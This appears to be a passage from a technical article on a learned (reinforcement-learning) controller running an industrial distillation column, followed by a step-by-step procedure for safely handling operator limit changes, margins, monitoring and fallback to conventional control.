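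Rule-based limits restricted the learned controller when it took over the valves. The plant's alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which are separate mechanisms that block an action or shut equipment down when a condition isn't met. Operators could return to conventional control at any time.

The first test of direct control lasted 35 days, in January and February 2022. In an interview in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall operators phoning to ask whether they could switch the controller off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The controller stayed on, and every product met its specification. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller ran stably for almost a year, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C, and used 40% less steam than manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to hold the liquid level.

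The accounts differ on how well the controller worked after changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. The later interview article says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the first test. The companies don't say whether these were the same shutdown, so it is hard to tell how much the plant can change before the controller needs a new version.

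The level stays within 5% of its target, and staff would like to keep it within 2%. They are building a new model and can return to the current one if it doesn't work. This precaution is worth copying whenever engineers retrain a policy.

None of the accounts reports whether operators ever changed the rule-based limits, or whether the controller receives them as inputs. No published account of this column, the Darmstadt network or the chiller plants describes what happened just after an operator changed a limit while a learned policy was in control.

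### What to do when a limit arrives

Without such a test to copy, engineers have to assemble a procedure from the parts that are supported by evidence. The procedure below assumes that the tank's policy was trained on limits from 59 to 90 and needs a one-degree margin.

The software first checks the limit against the policy's training. It accepts values from 60 to 90, and only in combinations that passed testing. It sends anything else to an engineer. If the policy was not trained on that kind of limit, the conventional controller takes over until the engineer has dealt with it.

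**2. The software should check that the plant can meet the limit**, assuming the least favourable plausible plant. Suppose the operator wants at least 55 degrees with the heater capped at 0.6. The tank can hold 60 degrees if its gain is 10, but only 54 if its gain is 9. If both gains are plausible, the software should warn the operator. When a limit is only briefly infeasible, the software should display the expected recovery time.

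**3. Apply the margin and decide how fast to change the limit.** With a one-degree margin, the policy receives 69 when the limit is 70. If the change is planned, the software can lower the limit gradually and finish before the deadline. On the tank with the delayed heater, without the margin, suddenly cutting the limit from 80 to 70 makes the temperature fall to 63.5 and then rebound to 73.0. Lowering the limit by one degree per step reduces the later peak to 71.2, but the tank takes ten steps to get below 70 instead of three. An urgent safety limit should therefore take effect at once. If a sudden change could cause a dangerous rebound, the conventional controller should handle it.

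The software compares each measurement with the model's prediction. A delay shows up immediately after a sudden cut, because the model predicts 72 degrees while the tank stays at 80. A wrong gain shows up as a steady difference. With a gain of 12, the tank would be about 1.2 degrees hotter than predicted while holding 70, which is more than the margin allows. Either way, the software should stop the gradual lowering of the limit and alert the operator.

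**5. Fallback.** If the old limit is still acceptable, the software can restore it. Otherwise, a conventional controller takes over, using the new limit. In Darmstadt, the learned policy resumed automatically once the temperature was back in range. After a limit change, automatic resumption could make the plant alternate between a policy that breaks the new limit and a fallback that brings the plant back within it, so an operator should have to switch the policy back on. The interlocks stay active throughout, with their own fixed thresholds.
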